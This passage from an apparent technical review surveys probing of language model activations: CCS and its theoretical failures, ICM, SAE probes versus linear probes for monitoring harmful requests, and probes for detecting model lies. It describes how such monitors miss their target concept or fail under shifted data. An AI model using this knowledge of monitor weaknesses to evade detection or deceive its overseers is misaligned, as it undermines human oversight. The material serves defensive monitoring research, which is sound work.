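Suppose the probe gives *p*⁺ = 0.9 and *p*⁻ = 0.2. The consistency term is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 and the confidence term is 0.2² = 0.04, so the loss is 0.05. The average of *p*⁺ and 1 − *p*⁻ is 0.85, so the answer is "Yes". A probe that gave 0.5 to everything would have a consistency term of zero but a confidence term of 0.25. The loss is zero only when one probability is 1 and the other is 0.

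Swapping the two probabilities, so that *p*⁺ = 0.2 and *p*⁻ = 0.9, leaves the loss at 0.05. The loss therefore cannot determine which end of the probe's scale means "true". Burns and colleagues scored both interpretations against the labels and kept the more accurate one, which uses the labels for a single binary choice. They also describe a way to make that choice that, in principle, needs no labels.

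Across ten datasets and five models, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers, corrected for bias towards one of the two options, and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. CCS's improvement over the 50% expected from guessing was a little under two-thirds of the supervised probe's. CCS was also robust when Burns and colleagues began the prompt with wrongly answered questions. This substantially lowered the accuracy of only one model's own answers, from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS's accuracy on that model went from 82.1% to 83.8%.

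### Any yes-or-no property fits the loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that the CCS loss does not pick out the logical structure that CCS relies on. The argument for CCS was that truth has this structure and little else does. For any yes-or-no property of the questions, such as mentioning an animal, let *h* be 1 for questions that have it and 0 for the rest. A probe with *p*⁺ = *h* and *p*⁻ = 1 − *h* has a consistency term of (*h* − (1 − (1 − *h*)))², which is zero. Its confidence term is also zero, because either *h* or 1 − *h* is zero. In the animal example, this probe answers "Yes" to every question that mentions an animal and "No" to every other question, and its loss is as low as that of a probe that gets every answer right.

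Their other theorem covers probes that are not perfectly confident. It uses a corrected confidence term, min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻, 1 − *p*⁺, 1 − *p*⁻)², because the original term rewards probabilities near 0 but not those near 1. Under the corrected loss, the pair (0.9, 0.2) scores 0.02. Subtracting each probability from 1 gives (0.1, 0.8), which has the same loss but reverses the answer. Reversing the answers to only a chosen set of questions can therefore turn any probe into any other classifier without changing its loss.

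These theorems show that such probes exist, but they don't show that training will find them. A linear probe can only use information that lies along some direction in the activations, and many arbitrary properties won't be represented that way. Still, the theorems remove the theoretical reason for expecting the probe to find truth. Which of the many equally good solutions training reaches depends on the model, the prompts and the optimiser, so whether the probe finds truth has to be tested by experiment.

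### Prominent features in place of truth

Farquhar and colleagues ran those experiments on three models, the largest being DeepMind's Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters. They trained each probe from 50 random starting points. Alongside CCS, they tested two standard unsupervised methods on the differences between paired activations. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the differences vary most, and clustering sorts them into two groups.

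In the simplest experiment, the task was to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, and each prompt ended with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. Without the extra word, all three methods classified the reviews well. With it, their accuracy on the reviews fell to chance (50%). PCA and clustering sorted the prompts by the random word instead. CCS's results varied with its starting point, and many of the 50 probes identified the word with 100% accuracy.

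A more natural version replaced the random word with a character's opinion, as in "Alice thinks it is positive". The methods then predicted Alice's opinion rather than the sentiment of the review. For one of the smaller models, which had extra training to follow instructions, this happened only when the prompt repeated the opinion several times. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may not have represented Alice's beliefs, since a feature for whether two words in the prompt match would give the same results.

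In a third experiment, the prompt used examples to show that Alice dislikes capitalism and gives wrong answers about companies, but it never stated her opinion on the question being asked. Almost half of the CCS probes matched Alice's wrong answers on companies while doing well on other topics. PCA and clustering mostly stayed accurate, so the problem does not appear every time a competing feature is present.

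Probes trained with labels worked well throughout, so the activations still contained the right answers. The unsupervised methods found something else because it was more prominent.

Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, explain where this preference comes from. They trained probes with only one of the two terms in the CCS loss, using Llama 2 7B and five datasets on which the full method works. Average accuracy was between 81% and 100% with the confidence term alone, and between 60% and 70% with the consistency term alone. So the term that expresses the logic of negation contributes less than the one meant to prevent uncertain outputs. The confidence term rewards large values, which favours directions along which the activations vary most. In the datasets where CCS succeeds, truth is often one of those directions.

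Schouten and Bloem also found a competing property that nobody had planted in the data. It appeared in COPA, a dataset of questions about everyday causes and effects, on which CCS averaged only 59% accuracy. They replaced the CCS loss with a calculation that returns a ranked list of directions. For each direction, it compares the variance of the sum of the two paired activations with the variance of the separate activations. A property that flips within every pair cancels out in the sum, so its direction ranks high. On COPA, two directions stood out. The top one tracked whether an answer described something pleasant or unpleasant. The second predicted the correct answer with 70% accuracy, slightly better than the best of 30 CCS probes.

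A ranked list is an improvement because it shows when there are several candidate properties. But it doesn't identify which one is truth, and Schouten and Bloem used the labels to confirm their candidate.

How well this approach can work depends on how many truth-like features a model has. Burns suggested there would be few enough for people to list them and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues disagree, arguing that a model that predicts internet text benefits from representing what political groups, cultures and famous people believe. Each set of beliefs can be as consistent under negation as the truth, and adding more rules of logic to the loss would not exclude them. For large models, this argument seems better than Burns's, though the experiments used only a few planted opinions and do not show how many such features exist.

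### Why some assumption is unavoidable

Earlier research on images produced a related, more general result about "disentanglement", which means recovering the separate factors that produced some data, such as an object's position and size in a picture, with one output for each factor. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that no method can do this from the data alone for every possible way of generating the data.

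The idea is easy to see with two factors. Suppose a program draws circles, and chooses each circle's position *z*₁ and size *z*₂ independently from the same bell curve. Define two new quantities:

*u*₁ = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)/√2 and *u*₂ = (*z*₁ − *z*₂)/√2

*u*₁ and *u*₂ are also independent and follow the same bell curve. Another program could choose *u*₁ and *u*₂ at random, calculate the position and size from them, and produce exactly the same collection of pictures. In that program, changing either factor both moves and resizes the circle. No one can tell from the pictures which program drew them, and a method that separates the factors of one program mixes up the factors of the other.

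The theorem extends this beyond bell curves. For any two or more independent factors with a probability density, infinitely many remixes lose no information, keep the joint distribution the same, and make each new factor depend on all the old ones. Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models on seven image datasets. They found that the random starting point and the settings mattered more than the choice of method, and they could not identify the good models without labels.

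Unsupervised methods could still work on language models despite the theorem. Locatello and colleagues note that real data may have structure that a method with suitable assumptions can exploit. For example, independent component analysis, a classical technique, can recover factors that combine linearly if their distributions are not bell-shaped. SAEs rely on similar assumptions about sparsity and linear directions, and CCS uses the extra information that two texts give opposite answers. Neither fits the theorem's conditions exactly, and Farquhar and colleagues call their own result "analogous" to the theorem, not a consequence of it.

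Here too, success depends on an assumption that may not be testable from the activations alone. Even a method that recovered a model's features uniquely would not determine which of them a person means by "truth" or "deception".

### Labels from the model's own predictions

Recent methods have had much better results by letting the model do more of the work. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced internal coherence maximisation (ICM), which searches for a whole set of labels at once. A good set has high mutual predictability, meaning that the model can predict each label from all the others, and few logical contradictions, such as two different answers to one sum both marked correct. Its score is

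*U* = α × (sum of the log probabilities of the labels) − (number of contradictions)

where α sets the balance between the two. The search starts with about eight random labels. At each step it picks an example, gives it the label that the model considers likeliest in view of the rest, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if *U* rises. If *U* falls, it usually rejects the change, and does so more strictly as the search goes on. The developers then train the model on the finished labels.

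| Task | CCS | ICM | Training on human or benchmark labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to maths problems | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| Judging answers that may repeat common misconceptions | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% |
| Telling which of two blog posts a man wrote | not tested | 79.7% | 80.5% |

The third row uses noisy crowdworker labels for comparison, and human annotators scored only 60% in the last row. The gap between CCS and ICM overstates the difference in search quality, because CCS trains a small probe while ICM retrains the model. Even so, the labels ICM found were nearly as useful as the correct ones.

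ICM also needs a person to name the target concept in words. Its prompts ask whether a claim is true, or whether one reply is more helpful and harmless than another, and the method relies on the model having learned the same meaning for those words. Wen and colleagues tested a case where the meanings differed. In each pair of poems, they counted the one that mentioned the sun as "better", but asked the model only which poem was better, and ICM did no better than guessing.

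### Competing features and rare cases

The standard benchmarks may overstate how well these methods work. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) point out in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that these datasets usually have no feature more prominent than truth and contain equal numbers of true and false examples. They tested CCS, PCA and several prompting methods on data without these advantages. One of the prompting methods is similar to ICM but needs less compute, and earlier work had found it about as accurate.

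Adding a character who agreed with one of two solutions to a maths problem lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation lowered accuracy by less than 5 points for most methods, and a change of tense by less than 2. Naming the concept in the prompt did not stop most methods from detecting a more prominent one. When the prompt asked whether statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact were factually correct, the predictions of every method except some combinations of PCA probes still matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy.

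The results on rare cases matter most for monitoring. The task was to rank malicious sequences of computer commands above safe ones. When 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe, as they would be in ordinary traffic, no unsupervised method had an AUROC above 0.75. A probe trained on a few easily obtained labels from an unrelated and much easier task, judging simple statements about which of two numbers is larger, scored 0.87 on Llama 3.1 70B, better than any of the unsupervised methods. It scored only 0.67 on the 8B version, so this kind of transfer isn't dependable.

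Combining several probes, or mixing unsupervised training with labels from easy tasks, helped in some tests but not in others. Canavan and colleagues also warn that failures can go unnoticed. Someone who uses these methods because they lack labels has none to check whether the method found the right concept.

### How close contrasts come to supervised probes

Another approach also uses paired texts but fixes in advance which text in each pair expresses the concept. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026) uses 250 pairs of matched sentences per concept. The concept's direction is the difference between the average activations for sentences that express the concept and for those that don't. No annotator labels the sentences, but whoever writes the pairs knows which sentence expresses the concept, so the pairs are effectively labeled.

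A difference of averages can miss information that a trained probe detects. Henry reports that in Gemma 2 2B, a probe trained on half of the pairs classified the other half with an AUROC between 0.89 and 0.999. Yet directions computed from the two halves had a cosine similarity of only 0.62 to 0.90 (1 would mean identical directions), compared with at least 0.96 in two other models. Gemma 2 spreads each concept over many dimensions, so 250 pairs were too few to estimate an average direction reliably.

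*The Geometry of Lies* (2026) tested whether directions made from contrasts between personas could detect deception without training on labelled lies. In one comparison, the best contrast had an AUROC of 0.919, against 0.97 for a supervised probe intended as an upper bound. With the threshold set for a 1% false positive rate, their balanced accuracies (the average of the accuracy on lies and on honest answers) were close, at 0.91 and 0.95. But another contrast, with an AUROC of 0.912 at the same layer, had a balanced accuracy of 0.50 at that threshold, no better than guessing, and a previously published contrast had an AUROC of only 0.593. Because the contrasts varied this much, a developer would need labelled lies to choose between them.

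Even with labels, the concept a probe learns can be ambiguous. If a model answers truthfully in every training example, "the correct answer" and "the answer the model gives" are always the same, so the labels fit both equally well. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) demonstrates this ambiguity with supervised probes in a game where a model sometimes lies. Probes trained to distinguish honest from deceptive instructions did not consistently rank the model's lies above its honest answers. To train a probe for lying, a developer needs examples in which the model was told to deceive and didn't, and others in which it lied without being told to.

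## Detecting a known concept when the labels are clean

With enough labelled examples, a developer can train a linear probe on raw activations without using unsupervised methods. Alternatively, they can train the classifier on SAE features, hoping that the SAE has already partly isolated the concept. Researchers compared the two approaches repeatedly in 2025 and 2026, mostly on open models from Google. The probe on raw activations usually performed as well or better, though the margin depended on the task and on how much effort researchers put into the competing methods.

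### Building an SAE probe

An SAE probe is a classifier that reads SAE features instead of raw activations. Kantamneni and colleagues build theirs in four steps:

1. Run each labelled prompt through the language model, save the activation at the last token, and pass it through the SAE's encoder to get a list of feature values.
2. For every feature, take the difference between its average value on the positive examples and its average on the negative ones, ignoring the sign.
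3. Keep the *k* features with the largest differences. The main experiments used *k* = 16, for probes that people can easily inspect, and *k* = 128, for accuracy.
4. Fit a logistic regression to those *k* values.

The regression gives each kept feature a weight and computes

*s* = *b* + *a*₁*f*₁ + *a*₂*f*₂ + … + *a*ₖ*f*ₖ

It then converts *s* into a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), that the concept is present. Training chooses the weights that minimise

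average of −log(probability given to the correct label) + μ(|*a*₁| + … + |*a*ₖ|)

The second term is an L1 penalty, like the one in the original SAE design. Here it sets the weights of unhelpful features to exactly zero. The developer picks the value of μ that works best on validation data, which are labelled examples kept out of training.

Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) point out in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* that the ranking in step 2 can place a large but uninformative feature above a small, informative one, because features differ in scale. Suppose one feature averages 10 on positive examples and 9 on negative ones, but varies by 5 in either direction within both groups. Another is always 0.5 on positive examples and always 0 on negative ones. The first has the larger difference in averages (1 against 0.5), although the second classifies every example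 correctly by itself. Kantamneni and colleagues found that rescaling the features before ranking them helped when *k* was below 32. With more features, the simple ranking was good enough, presumably because it still selected the useful ones.

### Why a sparse probe might generalise better

An SAE probe starts with a handicap, because the reconstruction *x̂* leaves out part of the activation *x*. Suppose we train a linear probe on reconstructions and it learns weights *w*. We can apply the same weights to the raw activation:

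*w*·*x* = *w*·*x̂* + *w*·(*x* − *x̂*)

If the reconstruction is perfect, the last term is zero and the two scores are equal. A linear probe on raw activations can therefore express any linear function of the reconstruction, up to that term. It can also use information the SAE didn't reconstruct.

An SAE's sparsity step can remove interference that a linear probe would add up. A reader replying to Smith and colleagues went further and argued that SAE features are "basically linear", so an SAE probe can learn only a subset of what a linear probe can. This is nearly right, but it overlooks the sparsity step. Suppose a concept covers ten kinds of weapon, each with its own feature, and interference from unrelated concepts adds 0.2 along each of the ten directions on a harmless prompt. A linear probe that sums the ten directions gives this prompt a score of 2, but gives only 1 to a prompt that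 contains one of the weapons at strength 1 and has no interference. A JumpReLU SAE with thresholds of 0.5 sets every 0.2 to zero before the probe sums the features, so the harmless prompt scores 0 and the weapon prompt scores 1.

A linear probe could choose better weights than these, but under superposition no choice removes all the interference. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) estimate that if a model has a million concepts and 100 are active at once, a method with a nonlinear step needs activations of about 920 dimensions to recover them, while a purely linear method needs about 20,000. Many language models have around 4,000, which is enough only for the nonlinear method. The estimates ignore constant factors and assume that concepts are sparse directions.

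Smith and colleagues had a different reason for hoping that SAE probes would do well. They divide what a probe can learn into noise, spurious correlations and true signal. Noise is specific to the training examples, and more data removes it. Spurious correlations hold throughout the original data but not elsewhere, while the true signal holds everywhere. A linear probe has thousands of weights, so it can combine many weak spurious correlations, whereas a probe limited to a handful of features can use only the strongest patterns. If harmful intent is a simple combination of a few basic concepts, such as danger and violence, and the SAE has a feature for each, the sparse probe should find those and little else. They therefore expected linear probes to do at least as well as sparse probes on familiar data, and sparse probes to do better on unfamiliar data.

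### A comparison on 113 datasets

Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, with prompts of 5 to 1,024 tokens. The tasks included spotting front-page headlines, deciding whether one sentence follows logically from another, recognising happy tweets, and telling whether a place is in Manhattan. They worked mainly with Gemma 2 9B and repeated the core experiments on Llama 3.1 8B.

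Five methods used the raw activations. Two were logistic regressions, one on the activations themselves (an ordinary linear probe) and one on their main directions of variation. The other three were a collection of decision trees, a small neural network, and nearest neighbours, which copies the labels of the most similar training examples. Each method was tuned over ten settings and trained on up to 1,024 examples.

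A comparison is unfair if researchers train many SAE probes and report whichever happens to do best on the test data. To avoid this, Kantamneni and colleagues imagined a practitioner who tries every available method on validation data and uses only the one with the highest AUROC. They then measured the chosen method's AUROC on separate test data, once with SAE probes among the options and once without. If SAE probes are useful, including them should raise the test AUROC.

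Adding SAE probes to the practitioner's options slightly lowered average test performance. The practitioner chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks. The best SAE probe also lost to the best baseline on average when the researchers compared them directly, so the selection procedure doesn't explain the result. The procedure does put SAEs at a disadvantage, because adding several SAE probes creates more chances for one of them to look good on the validation data by luck. The researchers also found no average benefit when the training data was scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled.

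SAE probes did better when the SAE had more active features per token and when the probe kept more features. The total number of features in the SAE hardly mattered. Tyagi and Heimersheim saw the same pattern in a spam-detection task, where a larger, sparser SAE did worse than a smaller, denser one. Sparsity makes features easy to interpret and was supposed to help probes generalise, but in these experiments more sparsity made the probes worse.

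### Reading more than the last token

In earlier work at Anthropic, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues reported that SAE probes had a slight advantage in detecting prompts about biological weapons. Their probes used max-pooling, which takes each feature's highest value on any token in the prompt. This helps when the evidence is a single phrase in the middle of a long text, because the activation at the last token may contain little information about it.

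They also max-pooled the raw activations for the baseline, taking each neuron's highest value across the prompt. A feature's highest value measures how strongly its concept appeared somewhere in the prompt. A single neuron's highest value is much less informative, since concepts generally lie along combinations of neurons and the neurons' maxima may come from different tokens. Kantamneni and colleagues found that pooling raw activations this way works poorly.

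They built a stronger baseline, an attention-pooled probe, which learns two lists of weights. One list, *q*, decides how much each token counts, and the other, *v*, scores the token for the concept. For a prompt of *n* tokens,

score = α₁(*v*·*x*₁) + α₂(*v*·*x*₂) + … + αₙ(*v*·*x*ₙ)

where αₜ is e to the power *q*·*x*ₜ, divided by the sum of the same quantity over all tokens. The α values are positive and add up to 1, so the score is a weighted average in which the probe itself learns which tokens to attend to.

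| SAE probe | Baselines | Share of datasets on which the SAE probe won |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Max-pooled | Last token | 19.6% |
| Last token or max-pooled | Last token or attention-pooled | 8.7% |

Pooling gives SAEs a large gain over baselines that read only the last token, but more than half of that gain disappears when the baselines can also read the whole prompt. Kantamneni and colleagues report using 60 datasets in the pooled experiments, but the three percentages fit 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46 better than any whole numbers out of 60. The differences between the rows therefore come from a small number of datasets.

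Gallifant and colleagues (2025) also reported that SAE probes beat their baselines on safety-related datasets. They pooled features over tokens, reduced each feature to active or inactive, and used all the features instead of the top *k*. Their neural baseline read only the last token. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) warns against attributing every positive result to pooling. The studies also differ in their features, classifiers and models, and no experiment has isolated the cause of each difference in results. Kantamneni and colleagues did test the reduction to active or inactive separately, and it made no significant difference.

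### When the test data change

Kantamneni and colleagues tested the hope that sparse probes would work well on unfamiliar data, using eight tasks whose test prompts differed systematically from the training prompts. For three tasks, they translated the test prompts into another language. For three others, about historical figures, they changed the spelling of the names or substituted cartoon characters. The remaining two tasks used existing versions of grammar and logical entailment tests that were designed to be harder. Each shifted test had 300 examples.

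Validation data from the original distribution can't show which method will still work after such a change, so they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression on raw activations. The SAE probe often generalised worse. The "living room" feature that was inactive on the French phrase came from one of these tasks. A linear probe trained on the same English sentences isn't limited to the directions the SAE learned, so it can learn whatever part of the concept English and French share.

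### Harmful intent in user prompts

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied one task, similar to a real monitor's, in more depth. The probe has to detect harmful user requests, whether or not the model then refuses them.

The 4,046 training examples combined harmful requests from one public collection with harmless instructions from another. To make the task harder, the researchers added jailbreaks, text meant to get a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse, to some of the harmful requests. They made other harmful-looking prompts harmless by adding an instruction, such as one to count the words. The shifted test set had 3,850 examples from different collections, with jailbreaks and harmless instructions that had not appeared in training. The researchers had also used SAE features to find formatting differences between harmful and harmless prompts, and removing these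 differences helped the linear probe as much as the SAE probes.

A linear probe on the activations of Gemma 2 9B had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation data, and about 0.999 on the shifted test set. No single feature from the original SAEs came close, even on the training data. Probes on about 20 SAE features could fit the training data and were nearly perfect on new prompts of the same kind, but did distinctly worse on the shifted set. The researchers had predicted the opposite. Choosing the features by difference in averages or with an L1 penalty made little difference. SAEs trained on conversations narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

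Part of this came from information the SAE had discarded, since linear probes on the reconstructions also did worse on the shifted set. With the original SAE, the loss of 0.048, from an AUROC of 0.999 to 0.951, means the probe ranks a harmless prompt above a harmful one in about 1 pair in 20 instead of about 1 in 1,000.

The linear probe scored 0.999, so this experiment could show sparse probes doing worse but left almost no room for them to do better. It is stronger evidence about linear probes, which did much better on a seemingly complex concept than Smith and colleagues had expected. They recommend linear probes for monitoring that takes little compute.

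Smith and colleagues could not tell whether the model lacks a simple concept of harmful intent or the SAE failed to learn it. Spurious patterns may also have features as clean as those of the true signal, in which case limiting a probe to a few features would not help it select the right ones. The team suspects a mixture of causes. After this and similar results elsewhere, it made basic research on SAEs a lower priority.

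One of those results came from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. Smith and colleagues report that in 2025 it found linear probes better than SAE probes at detecting deceptive behaviour.

### Choosing a feature by its description

A developer with no labelled examples might search the automatic feature descriptions for a concept and use the matching feature as a detector. In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured how well this works. They took 500 concepts from the descriptions of features in Gemma Scope, the public SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, and had a language model write texts that did and did not express each concept. Each concept had 144 training examples and about 72 test examples, some of them deliberately misleading, such as texts that used a related word in a different sense.

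| Method | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 |
| Asking a language model to rate the text | 0.929 |
| SAE feature chosen with the labelled examples | 0.917 |
| Counting words | 0.914 |
| SAE feature chosen by its description | 0.695 |

Each concept on the list came from the description of an SAE feature, which should have favoured SAEs, but that feature scored only 0.695 at detecting the concept. When Wu and colleagues instead used the training labels to pick the best feature, the score rose to 0.917. Most of the failure therefore came from choosing the wrong feature, which Wu and colleagues partly blame on automatic descriptions, since these tend to describe individual words and miss more abstract meanings. But a developer who has labels for choosing a feature could use them to train a linear probe instead, and the linear probe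 scored higher.

The benchmark is easier than a monitor's task. Counting words scored almost as well as the best SAE feature, so the concept must be detectable from vocabulary in many of the texts. Wu and colleagues also ran a version in which only about 1% of the test examples were positive. They reported the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is high only when both are high. For one layer of Gemma 2 2B, the F1 score of the difference between averages fell from 0.92 to 0.71 when positives became rare, and the score of features chosen by description fell from 0.77 to 0.28.

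### Results from 2026

Newer studies have mostly reproduced the gap, with one partial exception. Barin-Pacela and colleagues trained classifiers on eight text datasets, including short biographies, product reviews, news articles and computer code. On Pythia-70M, a very small model, SAE features and raw activations both gave 92.21% accuracy. On Gemma 2 2B, SAE features reached 94.63% and raw activations 95.62%.

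The exception was another unsupervised method, classical sparse coding. It solves a small optimisation problem for each activation to find the few features that best reconstruct it, whereas an SAE's encoder applies one fixed formula to every activation. Sparse coding learns its feature directions by alternating between solving these problems and adjusting the directions. Its features reached 92.38% on Pythia-70M and 95.79% on Gemma 2 2B, where they beat the SAE on all eight datasets and raw activations on six.

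An unsupervised decomposition can therefore match raw activations, which earlier SAE results had left in doubt. But a lead of 0.17 percentage points is too small to justify much extra computation. The hoped-for advantage was in generalisation, which the experiment did not test because all the test data resembled the training data.

*Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) did test SAE probes on shifted data. Its modified training method improved them substantially, but probes on raw activations still did better. Barin-Pacela and colleagues also cite a 2025 case study by Heindrich and colleagues on answerability (whether a question can be answered), which found that SAEs trained on general text often fail to learn concepts that carry over between subject areas or layers. Barin-Pacela and colleagues add that SAEs have been more stable in specialised fields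 such as medicine.

Similar gaps appear outside language models. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026), a linear classifier recognised image categories with an F1 score of 0.998, against 0.897 for the best combination of SAE features. This comparison overstates the difference, because the classifier had more supervision and was scored on its own training data. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) examined a model trained on particle-detector data. A linear probe predicted errors in a particle's reconstructed direction with an AUROC of 0.925, so the information was present, but no single SAE feature passed the paper's tests for the same task.

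### What a probing result says about an SAE

Samuel Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, doubts that these experiments measure the quality of a decomposition. He thinks that even if an SAE split activations perfectly into understandable concepts and left nothing out, sparse probes on its features might generalise no better than ordinary linear probes. "Harmful intent" could be a mixture of hundreds of the model's concepts, and a probe limited to 20 of them would miss most of it. On this view, the experiments tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts. Marks thinks this is reasonable to test, but that a negative result counts more against interpretability in general than against SAEs.

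Neel Nanda, a co-author of both the 113-dataset comparison and the harmful-intent study, replied that SAEs should be useful for tasks people care about, such as detecting harmful intent. Nanda would have been satisfied with SAE probes that were slightly worse than linear probes, but a large gap suggests that the SAE did not find the right concepts, whatever the reason. Nanda also said that the case against SAEs includes failures on other tasks and known faults such as absorption, as well as the probing results.

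Marks is right that a perfect decomposition could fail this test. But Nanda's reply is the one that matters to someone building a monitor, because they need a detector that works, and a faithful decomposition doesn't help them if the detector fails. Artificial data can help show whether current SAEs are at fault, because researchers know the true features.

*SynthSAEBench* (2026) generates such data. Linear probes detected its 4,096 most common features with an average F1 score of 0.974, while the best SAE design reached about 0.88. Every target is a true feature by construction, so a mismatch between human concepts and the model's cannot explain the gap. The SAEs failed to recover features present in the data, even though these were the most frequent and should have been the easiest to learn.

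Barin-Pacela and colleagues ran a simulation relevant to Marks's hypothetical. The classifier had to detect one hidden factor, and the test data contained combinations of factors that never occurred together in training. When the researchers supplied the true directions, sparse coding reached about 97% accuracy on the new combinations. When sparse coding had to learn the directions, it reached 92% with up to 500 factors, compared with 83% for a linear probe. With many more factors, it learned poor directions and fell behind. SAE features had no consistent advantage at any size. Replacing the SAE's encoder with sparse coding while keeping the SAE's directions did not help, so the directions were wrong.

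In this simulation, a good enough decomposition generalises better than a linear probe, as Smith and colleagues had hoped. But the target was a single true factor, so the result is weak evidence about a concept like harmful intent if the model represents it as a mixture of factors, which is the case Marks had in mind.

Marks suggested a fairer test, in which people choose which features a probe may use based on their understanding of those features. Kantamneni and colleagues had already tried something close to this on three of their shifted tasks. They gave a language model the descriptions of a probe's eight features and asked it to rank them by relevance, so they could drop any that looked spurious. Keeping only the top-ranked feature raised the AUROC by 0.052 on the entailment task and by about half as much on the "living room" task. They concluded that the probe needed all eight features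 on the third task, which was to decide whether a historical figure was a politician. The gains were much smaller than the losses caused by the change in data.

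## Detecting a known concept when the training data are noisy or unrepresentative

Most of the comparisons so far gave every classifier plenty of correctly labelled examples. Developers often lack such data because annotators make mistakes, there may be fewer than ten real cases, or privacy rules can force a company to train on invented examples. SAE probes might do better under these conditions, because a classifier that combines only a few meaningful features has fewer ways to fit bad data. Several teams have tested this since 2024, with conflicting results.

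### Chance patterns, spurious correlations and true signal

Smith and colleagues distinguished between noise, spurious correlations and true signal, and this distinction matters when the training data are bad. Suppose a developer trains a detector for harmful requests on 1,000 prompts. If the harmful prompts happen to mention food slightly more often than the harmless ones, that is noise. If the harmful prompts come from a collection in which few end with a full stop, that is a spurious correlation, and adding a million more prompts from the same sources would not remove it.

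Testing a detector on new examples from the original sources shows whether it relies on chance patterns, but checking whether it relies on a spurious correlation requires examples from other sources.

Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, show how the two problems can combine. In their simulation, each example has a label *y* of +1 or −1, a core coordinate close to *y*, and many coordinates of pure noise. It also has a spurious coordinate close to 5*a*, where *a* equals *y* in 90% of the training examples. Training a linear probe usually includes a penalty on the sum of its squared weights. To produce a score of 1, the probe needs a weight of 1 on the core coordinate, which adds 1 to the penalty, or a weight of only 0.2 on the spurious coordinate, which adds 0.04.

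Training therefore favours the spurious coordinate, even though that coordinate is wrong for a tenth of the examples. With enough noise coordinates, the probe can fit that tenth through chance patterns in the noise. It then does very well on the training data but badly on test data in which *a* matches *y* only half the time.

Whitening reduces this problem by rescaling the activations before training, so that they vary equally in every direction and no two directions are correlated. The spurious coordinate's size then gives it no advantage. In the simulation, whitening gave nearly perfect accuracy when there were fewer noise coordinates than examples, and still helped considerably when there were more. It also made linear probes more robust on standard benchmarks. It doesn't require labels or knowledge of the spurious correlation, so a developer can add it to an ordinary probe without training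 an SAE. But it relies on spurious patterns being the large ones, which won't always be true.

### What wrong labels do

Let *μ*₁ be the average activation on real positive examples and *μ*₀ the average on real negative ones, with equal numbers of each. Now flip a fraction *η* of the labels at random. The examples labelled positive have the average (1 − *η*)*μ*₁ + *ημ*₀, and those labelled negative have the average (1 − *η*)*μ*₀ + *ημ*₁. The difference between them is

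(1 − 2*η*)(*μ*₁ − *μ*₀)

Flipping a quarter of the labels halves the difference. The random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so a developer needs roughly four times as many examples to estimate the difference equally well. In general, flipping a fraction *η* of the labels multiplies the number of examples needed by 1/(1 − 2*η*)².

| Labels flipped | Remaining difference | Examples needed |
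|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 1× |
| 10% | 80% | 1.6× |
| 25% | 50% | 4× |
| 40% | 20% | 25× |
| 50% | none | no number is enough |

Random label flips shrink the difference between the averages without changing its direction. This makes chance patterns a bigger problem, but enough data can make up for any flip rate below 50%. Systematic errors are worse because they create a spurious correlation that more data from the same annotators will not correct. For example, if annotators mark every harmful request framed as fiction as harmless, the difference between the averages also points away from fiction. Experiments that flip labels at random test only the effect of random errors.

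### Why ready-made features might help

A linear probe estimates thousands of weights, and each estimate has its own random error. Suppose an activation has 4,000 numbers, each of which varies independently within a class with a standard deviation of 1, and the averages of the two classes are 4 apart. With 500 examples of each class, the random error in the estimated difference between the averages also has a length of about 4. Flipping a quarter of the labels reduces the real difference to 2 but leaves the error at about 4.

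If 16 ready-made features contain the whole difference, the error is only about 0.25, because there are far fewer quantities to estimate. But if those features contain only a quarter of the difference, the classifier has very little signal to use. The table gives the AUROC of a classifier that uses the estimated difference as its weights.

| Input to the classifier | Correct labels | A quarter flipped |
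|---|---|---|
| All 4,000 numbers | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| 16 features with the whole difference | above 0.99 | above 0.99 |
| 16 features with a quarter of the difference | 0.75 | 0.74 |

With enough data, the first row would rise above 0.99, but the last row can never exceed 0.76. A small set of features therefore protects against label noise only if it includes the right ones. These figures are only illustrative because real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and a well-tuned logistic regression can do better than a difference between averages.

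The developer also has to choose the 16 features, usually with the same noisy labels. Among 16,000 irrelevant features and 1,000 examples, the largest chance difference between the classes is about 0.3 standard deviations. With 20 examples it is about 2, so an irrelevant feature can easily look better than a relevant one. The choice of features is therefore least reliable on small datasets, where probes most need improvement.

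### Training on synthetic prompts

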